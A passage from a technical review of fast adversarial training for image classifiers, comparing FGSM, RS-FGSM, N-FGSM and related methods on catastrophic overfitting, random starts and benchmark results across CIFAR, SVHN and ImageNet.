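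| 8/255 | 0.00% | 46.08% | 48.12% | 51.33% |
| 10/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 41.56% | 45.02% |
| 12/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 36.43% | 39.93% |
| 16/255 | 0.00% | 0.00% | 27.67% | 32.22% |

No method collapses at radii up to 6/255, so these rows show how the random start affects robustness apart from preventing collapse. RS-FGSM is 0.7, 1.0 and 1.5 points less robust than plain FGSM, and its clean accuracy is 0.5, 0.9 and 1.4 points higher. A weaker training attack would produce this pattern. N-FGSM, which also adds noise but does not clip the sum, is as robust as plain FGSM, so the drop in robustness seems to come from the clipping.

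RS-FGSM shows the same small loss of robustness on other datasets and networks. The experiments of de Jorge and colleagues and of Andriushchenko and Flammarion include 15 comparisons, on four datasets, in which neither FGSM nor RS-FGSM collapsed. RS-FGSM was less robust than FGSM in all 15, by 0.3 to 2.8 points. Many of these differences are too small to mean much alone, but together they support Zhao and colleagues' fourth premise, that a weaker attack trains a less robust network. Niu and colleagues' training runs also support it.

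The random start accounts for only part of the gap between RS-FGSM and multi-step training. At 6/255, RS-FGSM is 4.0 points behind ten-step PGD and plain FGSM is 2.5 points behind, which leaves 1.5 points for the random start. The gap between single-step and multi-step training also grows with the radius. N-FGSM never collapses, but it matches ten-step PGD only at 2/255 and is 3.2 points behind at 8/255 and 4.6 points behind at 16/255.

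### Where the collapse begins

RS-FGSM's robustness falls from 46.08% at a radius of 8/255 to zero at 10/255. This fits the limits mentioned earlier, 6/255 for FGSM and 9/255 for RS-FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found those limits by testing radii from 1/255 to 16/255 in steps of 1/255, with five seeds.

The main text of de Jorge and colleagues' paper puts RS-FGSM's failure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, which does not match the table. That statement is correct only for the wide 28-layer ResNet, where RS-FGSM scored 0.0% at that budget, but it accompanies plots for the 18-layer ResNet. For the 18-layer network, the two papers agree with each other and with Wong and colleagues' original result.

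The next table shows the smallest budget at which each method collapsed in de Jorge and colleagues' experiments, which tested budgets in steps of 2/255. A method counts as collapsed if its average robust accuracy was at least a quarter below N-FGSM's. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset | Network | FGSM | RS-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18-layer ResNet | 8/255 | 10/255 |
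| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 6/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18-layer ResNet | 6/255 | 8/255 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 6/255 | 8/255 |
| SVHN | 18-layer ResNet | 4/255 | 6/255 |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 4/255 | 6/255 |

The limit depends on the dataset and the network, but the random start raised it by one grid step in all six cases. Most papers on this subject train an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, which lies in the narrow range where the network is robust with the random start but collapses without it. On SVHN, training at the same budget fails with or without the random start.

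The radius at which plain FGSM collapses depends on the network. With a VGG-16, which lacks the shortcut connections of a ResNet, plain FGSM still reached 44.0% at 8/255 and collapsed only at 10/255. N-FGSM's default settings did not work on SVHN at 12/255, on SVHN with the wide network at 10/255, or on CIFAR-10 with the wide network at 16/255. In those cases, de Jorge and colleagues had to widen the noise or shorten the step.

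Close to the limit, the outcome varies between seeds. On CIFAR-10 with the wide network at 6/255, plain FGSM averaged 38.69% with a standard deviation of 26.54 points. Two robust runs at about 57% and one collapsed run would give almost exactly these figures, in which case the average would not be close to the result of any run.

Early stopping can also make a collapse look like a modest loss. At 16/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured 22.24% robust accuracy for RS-FGSM with early stopping, compared with 30.65% for ten-step PGD. Without early stopping, RS-FGSM ended at 0.00%, so the 22.24% comes from a network saved before its collapse. Early stopping also narrowed the gap by lowering the PGD result, which was 33.24% after full training. FGSM with the GradAlign penalty reached 28.88% without early stopping. Most of the 11-point gap between early-stopped RS-FGSM and fully trained PGD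 therefore comes from the collapse rather than from using a single step.

Results depend more on the test attack at large budgets. AutoAttack lowered the GradAlign network's score by 3.0 points at 8/255 and by 8.3 points, to 20.56%, at 16/255.

### Opposite results on ImageNet

On ImageNet the two papers contradict each other about which method collapses. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10.

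| Budget ε | FGSM, Andriushchenko and Flammarion | RS-FGSM, Andriushchenko and Flammarion | FGSM, de Jorge and colleagues | RS-FGSM, de Jorge and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.1% | 41.1% | 38.21% | 36.86% |
| 4/255 | 30.6% | 27.8% | 25.86% | 25.12% |
| 6/255 | 20.6% | 0.1% | 0.08% | 16.49% |

At radii of 2/255 and 4/255, neither FGSM nor RS-FGSM collapsed, and both papers found RS-FGSM slightly less robust. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that RS-FGSM collapsed and FGSM did not, while de Jorge and colleagues found the opposite.

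Both groups based their training on the recipe of Wong and colleagues, whose three stages use different image resolutions. Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed it to train a 50-layer ResNet. De Jorge and colleagues left out the resizing, which probably explains why their scores are lower throughout.

The learning rate may also matter. In the original recipe, it rises to 0.4 during the first epoch and falls to 0.04 over the next five. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's RS-FGSM run collapsed around epoch 3, when the rate, calculated from this schedule, was still about 0.26. While debugging, De Jorge and colleagues found that dropping straight to 0.04 after the first epoch made N-FGSM more robust at the two larger budgets. They saw no benefit for FGSM or RS-FGSM, but they suggest that tuning the schedule might help prevent collapse.

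Chance alone could explain the contradiction. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did not repeat their ImageNet runs with other seeds because of the cost, and de Jorge and colleagues give neither a seed count nor a standard deviation for theirs. Pan points out that four runs without a collapse are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collapse rate as high as 53%. The same calculation gives 63% for three runs and 95% for one. If 6/255 is close to the limit for both methods on ImageNet, either method could easily come out ahead in a single run of each.

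The ImageNet results therefore support the finding that clipping causes a small loss, but they don't show whether a random start delays or speeds up collapse there. They are also weak evidence about N-FGSM, which scored 17.12% at 6/255, only 0.6 points above RS-FGSM, and used the improved learning-rate schedule and a shorter step of 4/255.

### Longer training

Most of the results at 8/255 come from 30 epochs of training with a cyclic learning rate. Under that schedule, RS-FGSM did not collapse on CIFAR-10 with the 18-layer ResNet. But de Jorge and colleagues, citing two earlier papers, note that longer training makes a collapse more likely. In Jia and colleagues' 110-epoch run, described earlier, the random start only postponed the collapse.

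The short schedule may itself protect the network from collapse. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest, for two-step PGD, that a cyclic learning rate can act as implicit early stopping, because training ends with a learning rate close to zero before the network has had time to collapse. If so, a network that is still robust after 30 epochs might have collapsed with longer training, and its success doesn't show that the method prevents collapse.

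Longer training also causes robust overfitting, a gradual decline in robustness on test images. De Jorge and colleagues compared the 30-epoch schedule with a longer one from Rice, Wong and Kolter. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-50-10.

| Schedule and checkpoint | N-FGSM | FGSM with GradAlign |
|---|---|---|
| 30 epochs, last | 80.58% / 48.12% | 81.90% / 48.14% |
| Long, best | 80.80% / 48.48% | 81.57% / 47.86% |
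| Long, last | 83.18% / 36.56% | 84.13% / 36.17% |

N-FGSM lost 12 points of robustness between its best checkpoint and its last. This is far more than clipping causes, but the training curve showed no sudden drop, and the network kept three quarters of its robustness. Choosing the best checkpoint recovers all 12 points. After a collapse, however, the best checkpoint may come from early in training and be much less robust than the network would have been after a full run without collapsing.

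Under the long schedule, GradAlign's usual penalty weight of 0.2 no longer prevented a collapse, and de Jorge and colleagues had to raise it to 0.632. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had trained with GradAlign for up to 200 epochs without a collapse, so the number of epochs is not the only part of a schedule that matters.

### The FastAT benchmark

Pan and Yao's FastAT benchmark trains every method for 100 epochs, which tests the random start under harder conditions than the 30-epoch experiments. Pan tabulates the benchmark's results alongside those of his own method, which resets the weights to their running average when robustness drops. The next table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255, with the standard deviation between seeds. LIET, a 2025 method by Pan and three colleagues, is based on removing label information.

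| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% |
| RS-FGSM | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% |
| GradAlign | 47.99 ± 0.62% | 25.37 ± 0.14% | 17.87 ± 0.19% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% |
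| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% |
| Pan's method | 50.45 ± 0.20% | 27.15 ± 0.04% | 20.47 ± 0.11% |
| PGD | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% |
| PGD, averaged weights | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% |

No score in the table is near zero, even for plain FGSM, because the benchmark tests each run's best checkpoint, usually one from before a collapse. The benchmark finds this checkpoint by setting aside 1,000 of the 50,000 training images and attacking them with ten-step PGD after every epoch.

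Weight averaging also helps, because the running average of the weights changes slowly. Pan found 11 CIFAR-10 runs in the benchmark in which the current weights collapsed. The averaged weights collapsed in only four of these runs, 6 to 24 epochs after the current weights. On CIFAR-100, the averaged weights eventually collapsed in all nine runs he could examine.

Judging by the difference between FGSM and N-FGSM, a collapse on CIFAR-10 thus lowers the score in this benchmark by about ten points instead of removing nearly all robustness. The CIFAR-100 scores need the same caution. RS-FGSM scored 21.42% on CIFAR-100 in the benchmark, but all three of de Jorge and colleagues' runs at the same budget collapsed to almost zero after 30 epochs. The benchmark figure may well come from checkpoints saved before a collapse.

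The wide spread in RS-FGSM's CIFAR-10 scores is consistent with a collapse in one of its three runs. The mean is 43.09% and the standard deviation is 5.33 points, so if two runs scored equally and the third scored lower, the two would be at about 46.2% and the third at about 36.9%. The lower score is close to the 37.28% of plain FGSM, which collapses regularly. Pan lists individual seeds only for his own method, so this split is an inference, and other combinations would give the same mean and standard deviation.

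On this reading, RS-FGSM's average is 4.7 points below N-FGSM's partly because the two runs that did not collapse are about 1.6 points less robust, similar to the 2.0-point gap that de Jorge and colleagues found after 30 epochs. The collapsed run accounts for the other 3.1 points.

The shorter experiments support the same interpretation. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's 30-epoch runs, RS-FGSM scored 42.80 ± 0.58% under AutoAttack, almost the same mean as in the benchmark but with a ninth of the spread. The means are probably similar by coincidence, because the gain from weight averaging offset the damage from one failed run.

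Checkpoint selection does not always catch a collapse. One of Pan's runs kept 59.2% validation accuracy under ten-step PGD to the end, while its test accuracy under fifty-step PGD fell to 25.6%. ELLE, which penalises departures from local linearity, may have had the same problem. It averaged 32.46 ± 25.27% under AutoAttack and 39.77 ± 12.77% under the benchmark's other strong attack. These results would fit two runs at about 47% under both attacks and a third at 3% under AutoAttack and 25% under the other.

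The order of the best methods is less certain than the gap between them and RS-FGSM. FGSM-PGI, LIET and NuAT are within 0.2 points of each other on CIFAR-10, and Pan helped create both the benchmark and LIET. He also tuned LIET separately for each dataset, which matters a great deal for penalties like NuAT's. With the penalty strength chosen for CIFAR-10, LIET scored 11.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 27.15% after tuning. NuAT's poor results on the two harder datasets may therefore reflect its settings more than its design.

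### Clipped starts in the highest-scoring methods

NuAT and Pan's method have the highest CIFAR-10 scores among the fast methods. Both start from noise of size ε/2 with random signs, take a full step and clip. By the earlier calculation, their training attack has a mean displacement of only 0.75ε, less than that of RS-FGSM at its recommended step. A method can therefore score close to PGD with averaged weights even if the noise partly cancels the step, provided that a penalty keeps the network's outputs on clean and attacked images close together.

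These methods might still do better with a different start. De Jorge and colleagues combined the penalties from NuAT and GAT with N-FGSM's wider noise and no clipping. GAT is an earlier method by Sriramanan and colleagues that uses the same kind of start as NuAT. The table gives accuracy under PGD-50-10 on CIFAR-10.

| Budget ε | GAT, original start | GAT with N-FGSM | NuAT, original start | NuAT with N-FGSM |
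|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 80.04% | 79.96% | 79.49% | 79.52% |
| 6/255 | 59.16% | 60.06% | 57.93% | 58.88% |
| 8/255 | 50.98% | 51.80% | 50.10% | 51.12% |
| 10/255 | 43.34% | 44.97% | 34.35% | 44.62% |
| 12/255 | 14.93% | 38.71% | 17.54% | 38.24% |
| 16/255 | 1.25% | 27.87% | 3.29% | 29.19% |

At 2/255 the start made no difference. At 6/255 and 8/255 the clipped start lowered robust accuracy by about one point, and it lowered clean accuracy too. With the clipped start, NuAT began to fail at 10/255 and GAT at 12/255, with standard deviations of about nine points, which is consistent with only some seeds having fully collapsed. With N-FGSM's noise and no clipping, neither method collapsed at any budget up to 16/255.
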